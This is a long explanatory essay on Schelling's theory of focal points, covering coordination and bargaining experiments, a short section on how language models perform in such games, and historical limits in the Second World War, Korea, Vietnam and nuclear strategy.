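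A study of missing hikers shows how easily this can happen. Aharon and colleagues gave two AI models maps from 65 real searches, showing where each hiker was found, and asked whether that location was a place that stood out, such as a trail junction or an isolated lake. GPT-5.5 classified 36 of the 65 locations as focal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only 19. Before seeing where the hikers were found, the models had judged that all or nearly all of the maps contained features that could guide a search. A historian who sees a ceasefire line already drawn on a map faces much the same temptation to call it focal, although the hikers were not playing a coordination game.

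The guessing task can avoid this problem because it produces a forecast that could prove wrong. Researchers can ask one group what people will pick, record the answer, and then see whether a different group converges on it.

An observer's prediction fails fairly often. In the eight sets of names and photographs that Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested, the most common guess was also the most common choice among people trying to match in only four. The option that people named as different did better and came first in six, but in two of those six it had only 35% and 38% of the choices. In the other two sets, where an obscure odd one out appeared beside famous options, neither method predicted the most common choice, because no option was clearly ahead. Scattered guesses were not a reliable sign that players would fail to match, either. Guesses about Tianjin and the obscure presidents were widely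 scattered, yet players still matched nearly half the time.

An observer therefore has to know which kind of reasoning the players will use, and no theory yet settles that for every list. Robert Sugden, who helped develop the theory of team reasoning, and three co-authors concluded in 2010 that players move between the two kinds of reasoning in a way that neither theory explains. Still, people seem to look for differences among the options when none is famous, and to follow fame when one is. How the choice is framed also matters. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) found that people choosing from a list of five car makers most often named Ferrari, while people who could name any car maker most often said Ford.

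An observer can best predict a focal point by watching similar people attempt the same task, as in Schelling's prize test for limits on nuclear weapons. The objection is therefore weaker against the laboratory evidence than against using focal points to explain particular wars. An experimenter can give the same list to two groups from the same population. Someone studying a past war has no comparable group of commanders to ask, and often doesn't know what options the actual commanders considered.

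### Players from different countries

Enemies are also less alike than two students at the same university, so an option can stand out to one side and mean nothing to the other. Tianjin was obscure to most of the players in San Diego, but it would presumably be famous to players from China, who might find Buchanan and Pierce just as obscure.

The comparison between Amsterdam and Nottingham doesn't settle how much this matters, because the two groups saw different lists and never played each other. A better test would give people in two countries the same options, and pair some with compatriots and others with people from the other country. Suppose they could coordinate on an equal division of some money or an unequal one with a slightly larger total. If players in one country expected the equal division and players in the other expected the larger total, both groups would coordinate well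 with their compatriots but badly with each other.

That possibility is a reason to be cautious about any limit that seems obvious to observers from only one side. The problem may affect some of Schelling's limits less than others. A coastline looks the same on both sides' maps, but people can recognise a precedent only if they know its history.

### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems that produce text in chatbots, can also play these games, and they may choose different focal points from people. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists to more than 20 of them. Their main comparison used seven openly available models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

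When picking freely, the seven models together agreed more than people did. When trying to match, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but much worse than those in Nottingham. Models from a single family matched better than the full mix. The Llama models had a matching index of 2.24 on the Amsterdam lists and 2.50 on the Nottingham lists, compared with 1.85 and 2.18 for people. Qwen's scores were close to the human ones, at 1.92 and 2.14. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because 90 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 90 people, and a model that repeats itself will appear to coordinate.

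People and models differ more in their individual answers. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. When the researchers told the models to look for the option most unlike the others, the models most often chose "win nothing," which is distinct but not an answer many people would expect a partner to give.

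Setting the two GPT-oss models to reason more did not reliably improve their results, just as further reasoning did not help Schelling's couple in the department store. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is useless when the partner may see the options in a different order.

The researchers also mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two. When the task was to match, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than the index for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. This may be partly because the researchers told the model that its partner was another language model. When they instead told it to answer as a person from the relevant city, paired with another person from there, the differences shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. Five of the seven models in the main comparison date from 2024,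 so the scores may already be out of date.

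## Do focal points still work when each side prefers a different one?

The players who chose between Tianjin and Lincoln won the same $5 whichever name they matched on. Opposing armies usually prefer different lines, because a line along one river leaves one side with more land than a line along the next. When the sides prefer different matches, there is a payoff asymmetry. This asymmetry makes war a harder test for focal points than any game of pure coordination.

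Schelling tried a version of heads or tails in which players won nothing unless they gave the same answer, but one earned more if both said heads and the other earned more if both said tails. Heads was the choice of 16 of 22 respondents in one role and 15 of 22 in the other. At those rates, two people drawn from opposite roles would match about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins and about 75% in the version without a conflict of interest.

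The player who would get the smaller prize if both said heads still had a reason to say heads, because at least 68% of his opponents did. Heads gave him at least a 68% chance of the smaller prize, while tails gave him at most a 32% chance of the larger one, so tails made sense only if the larger prize was more than twice the smaller. Schelling thought that a rational player could "discipline himself to accept the lesser share if the clue points that way," provided that matching mattered much more than the difference between the prizes. But a result eight percentage points above chance, from 44 people, is modest evidence for a theory of war.

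### A difference of ten cents

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports a stricter test of Schelling's conclusion, which economists had often taken for granted. Respondents imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. Each would receive $100 if both chose the same building, and nothing otherwise. Of 60 respondents, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two of them would match 82% of the time. Another group answered the same question, except that one player would get $101 and the other $100 if both chose the Sears Tower, and the reverse if both chose the AT&T Building. Only 60% of these 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If people in the two roles behaved alike, they would match about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

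The skyscraper prizes were imaginary, but players in a simpler game could earn real money if both chose X or both chose Y, according to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) give the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of this research.

| Prizes for a match | Chose X | Chance of a match |
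|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

The smallest difference in payoffs reduced coordination the most. With ten cents at issue, or 2% of the prize, players coordinated much less often than they would have by tossing coins. If each role had the same number of players, the figures imply that roughly three-quarters of those who would do worse out of X chose it, but only about a quarter of those who would do better. Most players on each side were giving way to the other. With a dollar or more at issue, most players on both sides failed to coordinate because they held out for their own larger prize.

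Crawford and colleagues explained both patterns with a form of level-k reasoning. Their level-0 player leans towards whatever pays her more and looks at the label only if the payoffs are equal, so even a ten-cent difference stops the label from affecting her choice.

An invented example shows how this could lead both players to give way in one game and both to hold out in another. Suppose a level-1 player thinks there is a 54% chance that her partner will go for the partner's own larger prize. With prizes of $5 and $5.10, giving way is worth 54% of $5, or $2.70, and holding out is worth 46% of $5.10, or about $2.35. She gives way, and so does a partner who reasons the same way. If the larger prize is $6, holding out is worth $2.76, so both hold out. A level-2 player would do the opposite in each game, so the explanation works only if most players are level-1 players.

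The tie-breaker account also can't be right for every game. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, discuss an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) with three unlabelled options. One option paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another paid the reverse. When the third paid 9 to each, 69% chose it, although the tie-breaker account predicts that nobody above level 0 would. When the third paid 9 and 8, only 5.6% chose it, although it was just as distinct from the other two. Players would settle on the odd one out if it paid them equally and neither had to give up much.

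### Claiming objects instead of choosing labels

Crawford's players chose between descriptions of who would get what, which drew attention to the unequal prizes. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game that is closer to how armies take possession of things. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid. Each has a base on one side of it, and discs worth various sums of money lie between the bases. Without communicating, each player claims as many discs as she likes. If both claim even one of the same discs, they get nothing. Otherwise, each keeps what she claimed.

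A disc is worth the same however far it is from a player's base, so distance matters only as a hint. In some layouts each base has one disc nearer to it, while in neutral layouts all the discs are equally far from both bases. The table shows the 2020 review's figures for the share of the available money that players could expect to collect in games with two discs.

| Values of the discs | One disc nearer each player | Neutral layout |
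|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

With discs of £6 and £5, more than three-quarters of players on each side claimed the nearer one, even though half of them were accepting the smaller sum. The hint helped less as the values moved apart, and at £10 and £1 the improvement was too small to distinguish from luck. This pattern fits fairly well with Schelling's condition that matching must matter much more than the difference between the prizes, but the X and Y game doesn't fit, because players there did worst when the difference was smallest.

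*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people use a hint about discs but ignore one about letters because words like "claim" and "agreement" remind them of real bargaining, and because a nearby object can seem to belong to the person beside it. The letter X has no such connection with either player. But closeness was also a stronger cue. When there was no conflict of interest, it produced 84% success, compared with 64% for the letter X. The strength of the cue, rather than the difference between objects and labels, may therefore explain some of the gap between the two sets of experiments.

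Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, varied the strength of the focal point. Two players had to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white ones, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. In the games with a conflict of interest, one white slice paid the same two prizes as the red slice but swapped who received which. The prizes ranged from nearly equal (£10.10 and £10) to far apart (£15 and £6). The share of players choosing red was about 20% higher with eleven slices than with two, and the increase was much the same with and without a conflict. The conflict made players less willing to choose red, however many slices there were. When the slices also differed in their total payoff or in how unequally they paid the two players, making red more prominent mostly had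 no effect.

In a second experiment, each person saw all the pies, and players chose red more often in almost every game, even when the pie had only two slices. The researchers think people who saw how useful the red slice was in one pie applied the idea to the others.

### Unequal shares and rival preferences

Someone who refuses the smaller prize may dislike getting less than her partner, or she may want the other match, where she would get more. The usual games don't separate these motives. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates them with a story about a couple who must meet for dinner but can't talk to each other. If he prefers steak and she prefers pizza, they want different restaurants. If they are choosing between two equally good pizzerias, she will enjoy the meal more than he does wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one pizzeria.

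One player got more money than the other whichever option they matched on, by as much as £17 to £4. Players still matched more often than when they wanted different outcomes, though less often than when the payoffs were equal. Conflicting preferences were the main obstacle to matching. A government might therefore accept a limit that favours its enemy if every available limit would do the same, but resist an equally unfavourable one if it could see a better limit nearby.

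Governments often don't know how much a line is worth to the other side. The 2019 experiment tested whether this kind of uncertainty helps players coordinate, by giving each disc a separate value for each player. In one condition, players knew their own values but not their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. A player who knew only that she preferred the farther disc had no information about what her partner would do, so she would have done best to follow the hint and claim the nearer one. But players followed their own values, and claimed the nearer disc less often than people who knew there was a conflict. The hint worked better when neither player knew which disc was worth more to either of them, but still not as well as in pure coordination.

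### What ninety seconds of bargaining changed

Schelling expected focal points to influence negotiations too, partly because talks with a fixed deadline must end in a last moment when neither side can reply to the other. That moment is a tacit game, and if both sides know how it would end, neither will accept less beforehand than it would get then. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this by letting players see each other's claims and change them for 90 seconds. The table covers four of their games. For the games with two discs, it pools both sets of sessions, which makes 156 pairs; the other games had 72 and 84 pairs.

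| Discs, from left to right | Split that closeness suggested | Took it | Main alternative | Got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 / £5 | £6 and £5 | 64% | The reverse, 33% | 3% |
| £8 / £3 | £8 and £3 | 41% | The reverse, 33% | 24% |
| £2, £1 / £4, £4 | £3 and £8 | 0% | £5 and £6, either way, 94% | 4% |
| £5 / £5 in the middle / £5 | £5 each, with £5 unclaimed | 11% | £5 and £10, either way, 77% | 12% |

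Players usually divided all the money and looked for the most equal way to do so. Closeness mattered mainly when two divisions were equally good by both standards, and then it helped to decide who got the larger share. With discs of £6 and £5, the split based on closeness was about twice as common as its reverse. With discs of £8 and £3, it was also more common, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In the third game, nobody accepted the £3 and £8 split based on closeness, because a split of £5 and £6 was available.

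Players gained far more from being able to respond to each other than from the hint. In the neutral game with discs of £6 and £5, they collected at least 95% of the money, compared with 49% in the silent version. Many pairs agreed within 30 seconds and many others in the last ten seconds, which fits Schelling's view that the deadline matters. But he also expected the obvious outcome of the silent game to govern the talks, and here players often chose something else. When the discs differed more in value, as with £8 and £3, almost a quarter of pairs ended with nothing, even though each player could see what the other was claiming.

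The 2025 experiment returned to silent play, but players now lost only the discs that both had claimed, so claiming everything never earned a player less than a smaller claim and sometimes earned more. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of the 100 participants claimed everything. Most of the others claimed a share from the most equal possible division of all the discs, and they favoured the discs near their own base. Isoni and colleagues see these smaller claims as evidence of team reasoning, because players who thought only of their own best reply would have claimed everything. The results are less encouraging about restraint between enemies. Even in the game where the fewest people claimed everything, two randomly paired players would both hold back only about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

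### From small prizes to war

Most of these players were students, and those in the 2014 experiment earned about £15 on average. The 2020 review describes a test of whether higher stakes matter, in which Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tripled all the payoffs. The larger prizes led more players to choose the salient label in pure coordination games, but not in games where each player preferred a different match.

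Tripling all the payoffs, however, leaves the conflict of interest as large as before relative to the prize, while a catastrophic war would make it smaller relative to what is at stake. Suppose two players can win $5 and $6, but both lose $100 if they fail to match. The worse match is then $105 better than failing, and the better one $106. A player should give way if she thinks the chance that her partner will insist is above about 50.2%, and a weak hint could make her that confident. This arithmetic supports Schelling, but the worst result in the experiments above was going home without a prize, so they don't show whether people facing disaster reason this way.

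The ten-cent game gives reason for doubt because its conflict was also tiny and its players did worst of all. But they failed by deferring too much to each other, which is usually less dangerous in war. If both sides stop short of a line that either would have accepted, they fight a smaller war than they would have settled for. (Schelling's map puzzle is an exception, because there he assumed that a large gap between the armies would lead to a clash.) It is more worrying when each side holds out because it expects fear of disaster to make the other retreat. The pairs who lost everything over £8 and £3 behaved in much this way.

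Armies can usually see at least some of each other's moves. The 2014 results suggest that this helps enemies find a limit, but not necessarily the most obvious one on the map. The side that moves first may determine which limit they settle on. The 2020 review reports an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993) in which two players preferred different matches, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Pairs reached one player's favourite 19% of the time when neither had a special role. This rose to 62% when that player chose first, even though the partner couldn't see the choice, and to 96% when that player could send a message. A government that announces a limit early might gain a similar advantage, although sending a message carried no penalty in the laboratory, and an enemy may suspect a trick.

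The effect of repeated play is harder to judge. Practice can help. In a study by Agranov and Schotter (2012), which the 2019 paper discusses, players learned over many rounds to coordinate on the salient label. But those players had only rough information about payoffs and kept changing partners. Two enemies who meet repeatedly can retaliate, take turns accepting the worse outcome, or refuse to yield for fear of having to yield next time. In their 2014 study, Isoni and colleagues deliberately made turn-taking difficult by rotating partners within groups of four. Single-round games provide no evidence about retaliation, which Schelling relied on to keep a limit in force.

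Two smaller findings concern who decides. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly reassuring because governments decide in groups. Jackson and Xing (2014) gave Americans and Indians the same three options and found that Indians were more likely to follow a label that drew attention to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more when the label drew attention to the equal one. Enemies from different countries may therefore notice the same hint but disagree about whether to follow it.

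The form of the limit probably also matters. Dividing territory is much like claiming discs, where closeness still worked as a focal point despite a moderate conflict of interest. Banning a weapon is more like the X and Y game, because both sides have to settle on the same rule and neither rule is closer to either side. If the comparison holds, the laboratory evidence supports rivers and borders as focal limits more than it supports bans. No experiment described here has tested the comparison.

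Robert Sugden, who worked on the 2013 and 2014 disc experiments, applied the idea to the Cold War in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). He suggested that the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, because each tacitly conceded the other's sphere of influence. Hungary and Cuba resemble discs lying near one player's base, but the experimenters made sure that distance did not affect a disc's value or how easily a player could take it. Soviet troops could reach Budapest far more easily than American troops could, and the reverse was true of Havana, so each government might have given way because it was weaker there.

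## Did the limits of earlier wars fall where the theory says?

In the laboratory games, rivers and borders seemed to make better focal limits than bans on weapons, but Schelling's best example from a real war is a ban. Britain and Germany both had poison gas throughout the Second World War, and neither attacked the other with it. A limit supports his theory only if it is distinct, both sides recognise it, and it holds because it is distinct. The historical evidence is much better on the first two conditions than on the third, because governments usually have more than one reason for restraint.

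### Poison gas

Schelling listed rules the enemies might have adopted instead of a complete ban on gas, such as allowing it only against soldiers, only in defence, only from vehicles and projectiles, or only after a warning. He thought some of these made sense and many might have affected the two sides more evenly, but only "no gas" left neither side guessing what was allowed.

The enemies had stated this limit explicitly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and when the war began, Britain and Germany exchanged promises to respect it. Schelling acknowledged that the agreement not to use these weapons had antecedents but still called it largely tacit.

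Several incidents could have ended the restraint, but the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) describes in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* how both sides played them down. In 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, but took no action.

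The worst case came in December 1943, when German aircraft hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The raid killed about a thousand civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy used it first. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

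A simple ban makes violations easy to notice, but its simplicity can't explain why these commanders decided not to count violations they had noticed. They must also have wanted the ban to last.

The ban also did not hold everywhere. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. By 1942 Britain had reports that left little doubt about this, but its army preferred to ignore them because retaliation might have led Japan to use gas in India. "No gas" was as simple a rule in China as in Europe, so simplicity alone was not enough to make it hold.

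### Why did only one of three limits hold?

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares gas with two other forms of attack that governments had condemned between the wars. According to his 1994 article, the governments recognised a distinct limit in all three cases when the war began and wanted to keep it.

| Form of attack | Rule when the war began | What happened between Britain and Germany |
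|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | No first use, under a treaty and wartime promises | The limit held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships | No sinking without providing for the safety of those on board, under a treaty reaffirmed in 1936 | Germany had largely abandoned the rule by October 1939, and Britain did so in spring 1940 |
| Bombing of cities | No attacks on undefended civilians and cities, under an informal understanding | Britain began a strategic offensive in May 1940, and raids on both capitals from August ended the remaining restraint |

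A treaty was evidently not enough, since the submarine rule broke down months before the informal understanding on bombing.

Schelling's theory does better. The limit on gas excluded a whole weapon, while the limits on submarines and bombers only restricted how they could be used. A submarine captain had to work out what kind of ship he saw. A bomber crew could aim at a factory and hit the houses beside it, which made the line between military and civilian targets partly a matter of degree. But the air war also had simpler limits. At first neither side strategically bombed the other's homeland, and once they began to, both still spared the capitals. These limits differed in kind from the alternatives, yet they failed within a year.

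Legro's own explanation is military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Commanders prepare for the kind of war they believe in and interpret ambiguous events in ways that favour it. Germany's submarine force believed in attacking trade. Hitler had ordered strict restraint, yet on the evening Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken her for an armed ship zigzagging without lights, although the evening was clear, her lights were on, and she was not zigzagging.

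British submariners had trained to attack warships. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away. The submarine's captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove him off. He could lawfully have torpedoed the *Bremen*, because the German navy was using her as a troopship.

The two countries' roles were reversed in the air war. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had argued since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale. When British bombers attacked German towns in May 1940, the German air force, which saw its main task as supporting the army, did not retaliate in kind. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers aiming for factories and refineries some twenty miles east of London bombed the city by mistake, killing four people. The next day Churchill called for retaliation,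 and about a hundred British aircraft set out for Berlin.

Neither British nor German forces had much enthusiasm for gas. British army officers resented the civilian chemists and special companies that came with it. In 1944 Britain's chiefs of staff, led by the RAF, did not want gas to displace the high explosives and incendiaries their bombers already carried. German doctrine relied on fast movement, and gas would have clogged the supply lines.

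Legro tested four explanations of unintended escalation against seven cases from these three kinds of warfare. The explanation based on military culture correctly predicted all seven outcomes. The usual view, that all military organisations tend to push for escalation, was right about three. Explanations based on the confusion of battle and on each side's fear of being struck first were right about two each. But seven cases are not many, and Legro scored the explanations himself, including the military-culture one he had proposed. Churchill's motives are also uncertain. He had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September, and some historians think he wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields. Legro found little direct evidence for that.

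Fear of retaliation is the most obvious rival explanation for the restraint over gas. It explains why Japan used gas against China, and why Britain's chiefs of staff were alarmed in 1942 when Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too. But Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's ships and cities, yet the other two limits failed. Even as Germany collapsed in 1945 and had less to lose, its army still moved chemical stocks out of the enemy's path so that no accident would give the Allies an excuse.

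Another possibility is that neither side was ready for a gas war. In late 1940 British officials doubted whether their country could retaliate. But both countries had weapons, plans and trained troops for gas warfare, and they hadn't prepared more extensively partly because their armed forces disliked gas. This makes it hard to separate the effects of unreadiness from those of military culture.

Some of these explanations are compatible with Schelling's. He explained why any limit on gas would be "none" rather than "some." Fear and military culture better explain why both sides preferred keeping that limit to breaking it. In terms of Myerson's games, culture could affect the payoffs, since a service that sees little use for a weapon gives up little by not using it.

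### Korea: the parallel, the waist and the river

Korea had several obvious places where the fighting could stop. The sea surrounded most of the battlefield, and the Yalu marked most of the northern border. The peninsula narrows at the "waist," which lies between the Yalu and the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the country since 1945. Schelling thought an advance or retreat could stop at the waist for the same reasons as at a river.

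In the autumn of 1950, the armies crossed both the 38th parallel and Korea's narrow waist. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and by the end of September American-led United Nations forces had driven its army back to the parallel. Early on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if South Korean troops crossed alone.

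Zhou's threshold was very distinct, since it combined a line on the map with the nationality of the soldiers crossing it. Officials in Washington nevertheless discounted the warning. They thought Panikkar was too friendly to Beijing to be reliable, and suspected a bluff to influence a coming vote at the United Nations. They also believed China had missed its best chance to intervene, when UN forces were close to defeat in the summer. American troops crossed the parallel within days. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October, and a large offensive in late November drove the UN forces back into the South.

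The warning failed because only one side treated the parallel as a threshold. Washington thought North Korea had already erased that line. The Americans were also winning, and had little reason to accept a limit that seemed to protect only the enemy. Their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, at first kept non-Korean troops out of the provinces along the northern border, but he lifted that restriction on 24 October. In November Britain proposed a buffer zone south of the Yalu, without success.

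Stopping at the parallel might not have kept China out. Historians who have used Chinese documents, such as Chen Jian, argue that Mao Zedong was inclined to intervene even before the Americans crossed it, for reasons well beyond the safety of the border. If so, Zhou's threshold may have been partly a justification for a decision that Mao had nearly made.

The Yalu worked better as a limit on the air war. China's airfields in Manchuria became a sanctuary, meaning territory an enemy could attack but by tacit rule does not. American aircraft bombed the Korean ends of the bridges across the river and spared the Chinese ends. The Communist air forces did not attack the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. Neither side kept to these limits perfectly. American pilots sometimes chased enemy jets across the river, and North Korean biplanes made small night raids on airfields around Seoul.

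The river made the American limit easy to recognise, but Washington had other reasons to respect it. China had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, and American leaders feared a wider war they were not ready for. The restraint on the Communist side is harder still to interpret. Communist jets had a short range, and American bombers repeatedly wrecked the North Korean airfields that would have put the South within reach. The difficulty of reaching Pusan could therefore explain why Communist aircraft stayed away from it, even without a focal point.

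### The Soviet pilots

Meanwhile, from November 1950, Soviet pilots secretly flew MiG-15 jets against American aircraft over North Korea. Their planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the sea and the front line, where the enemy might have captured a pilot. Americans monitoring the radio heard the pilots speaking Russian. By 1952 American intelligence was describing a de facto air war between the United Nations and the Soviet Union, but neither Washington nor Moscow announced it.

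The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that rivals sometimes protect each other's secrets to keep a war limited. Hiding its pilots allowed Moscow to help its allies without openly challenging the United States, and to show that it did not want a general war. Washington avoided public demands to retaliate by keeping quiet about what it knew. Each government could see that the other was taking part in the deception, which gave both some reassurance.

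A limit can therefore continue to hold, at least for a time, after one side breaks it, if neither side acknowledges the breach. The British army seems to have relied on the same idea in 1940. The War Office thought Italy might use gas in Ethiopia and told its commander in the Middle East not to publicize any such attack, because it did not want to draw attention to a breach that Britain might not punish.

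Carson's argument changes what counts as the limit. If the rule was that Soviet and American forces must not fight, it failed in November 1950, but a rule against fighting openly lasted the whole war. The second rule fits Schelling's theory well because open and secret participation differ in kind. Redefining a limit after it has been broken is risky, but the evidence is stronger here because the Soviet restrictions on markings and flight areas show that Moscow was trying to observe a limit at the time.

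Secrecy also requires cooperation from everyone who knows. It worked over North Korea because the pilots fought far from reporters and were rarely captured. A ground army or a raid on an American city would have been impossible to hide.

### Vietnam: a line and a scale

American leaders applied the lesson of Korea in Vietnam. By 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam, but it never sent an army across the 17th parallel into the North. In 1965 China warned through diplomats that it would fight if the Americans carried the war to China, and Washington took the warnings seriously, as it had not in Korea. China also sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam that year. About 320,000 served there over the next few years, with little publicity.

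The limit was distinct, and both Washington and Beijing recognised it. It probably held mainly because American leaders feared another war with China, while the parallel showed them where that danger would begin. The limit survived small crossings. The Americans supported commando raids on the northern coast, and in 1970 their special forces landed at Son Tay, near Hanoi, to try to free prisoners. Hanoi did not observe the line at all. It sent large units south and denied that they were there. The tacit limit was therefore between the United States and China, and did not bind North Vietnam.

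The American bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, worked differently. It lasted from March 1965 to November 1968, starting with targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and gradually moving north. Washington added targets, paused the raids and resumed them. Its civilian planners hoped each increase would warn Hanoi of worse to come and each pause would give it a chance to respond. North Vietnam kept sending troops and supplies to the South.

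Critics blamed the theorists of limited war. According to Cannon's *The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63* (1989), Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and their advisers saw Vietnam as a fair test of the new American strategy. Colonel Harry Summers, a prominent military critic, complained that the army had come to define a limited war by the means used rather than by its political objectives. The political scientist Robert Pape later linked the gradual bombing directly to Schelling, describing it as an attempt to coerce an enemy by slowly raising the risk of future damage. Schelling had given the critics some grounds for this in *Arms and Influence*, where he wrote about bombing as a form of bargaining and treated the air strikes after the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as an apt reprisal.

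Schelling's defenders can reply that his theory of limits predicts the failure. He described limited war as "a lumpy, discrete world" in which people recognise differences of kind more easily than differences of quantity. A few more raids, or targets a few miles further north, had no obvious meaning. Hanoi could take a slow increase as a threat of worse to come or as a sign that Washington was afraid to go further. Keeping ground troops out of the North was a much clearer limit.

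The reply is only partly convincing, because the two policies had different purposes. The limit on ground troops was meant to keep China from fully joining the war, while the bombing was meant to make Hanoi give up the unification of Vietnam. Hanoi may have understood the message and decided that unification was worth the damage, in which case a clearer signal would have failed too. Schelling seems to have seen a similar difficulty. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), reports that a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, consulted Schelling in 1964 about what bombing might persuade Hanoi to do. The two men struggled to find a good answer, and Schelling advised that if the bombing did not work within a few weeks, it never would.

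Cannon opens his study with a warning from Robert Osgood, another theorist of limited war, that a war may test a theory no better than peace does, because too many causes combine in ways that never recur. The warning applies to Schelling's defenders as well as his critics. In Vietnam, the ground limit held and the graduated bombing failed, but fear of China could explain the first and Hanoi's determination the second, even if differences of kind make no better limits than differences of degree.

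## Was "no nuclear weapons" the only nuclear limit that could hold?

The United States lost more than 36,000 troops in Korea and about 58,000 in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon in either war. For much of that time, its strategists argued about whether it should. They called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons the firebreak, after the strip of land cleared to stop a forest fire. They disagreed about whether a war that had crossed it could be held at any other limit.

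### The case for usable nuclear weapons

The Eisenhower administration took office in 1953 and wanted to defend its allies without paying for armies as large as those of the Soviet Union and China. In a National Security Council paper that October, it declared that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had complained to the council that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this distinction, which he thought was false. In 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet.

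Eisenhower was more careful in practice. When China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, the American air force had plans for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, but he insisted that any fighting begin with conventional weapons.

Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, made the most detailed case for limited nuclear war in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He suggested that Washington announce its limits before a war. It would use no weapon above 500 kilotons, about 33 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, unless the enemy did so first. It would spare cities more than about 500 miles behind the front, and closer ones if inspectors confirmed that they were open. Most of these limits were matters of degree, but with an announcement nobody would have to guess them.

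When one side announces a numerical limit, the enemy learns the number but not whether that side will keep to it when it is losing. By 1961, in *The Necessity for Choice*, Kissinger had changed his mind and put much more weight on conventional forces. The Soviet arsenal had grown, and neither the American armed services nor the allies could agree on what a limited nuclear war would look like. Enemies were unlikely to find limits in a few hours when the services and allies had failed to agree on them with years to talk.

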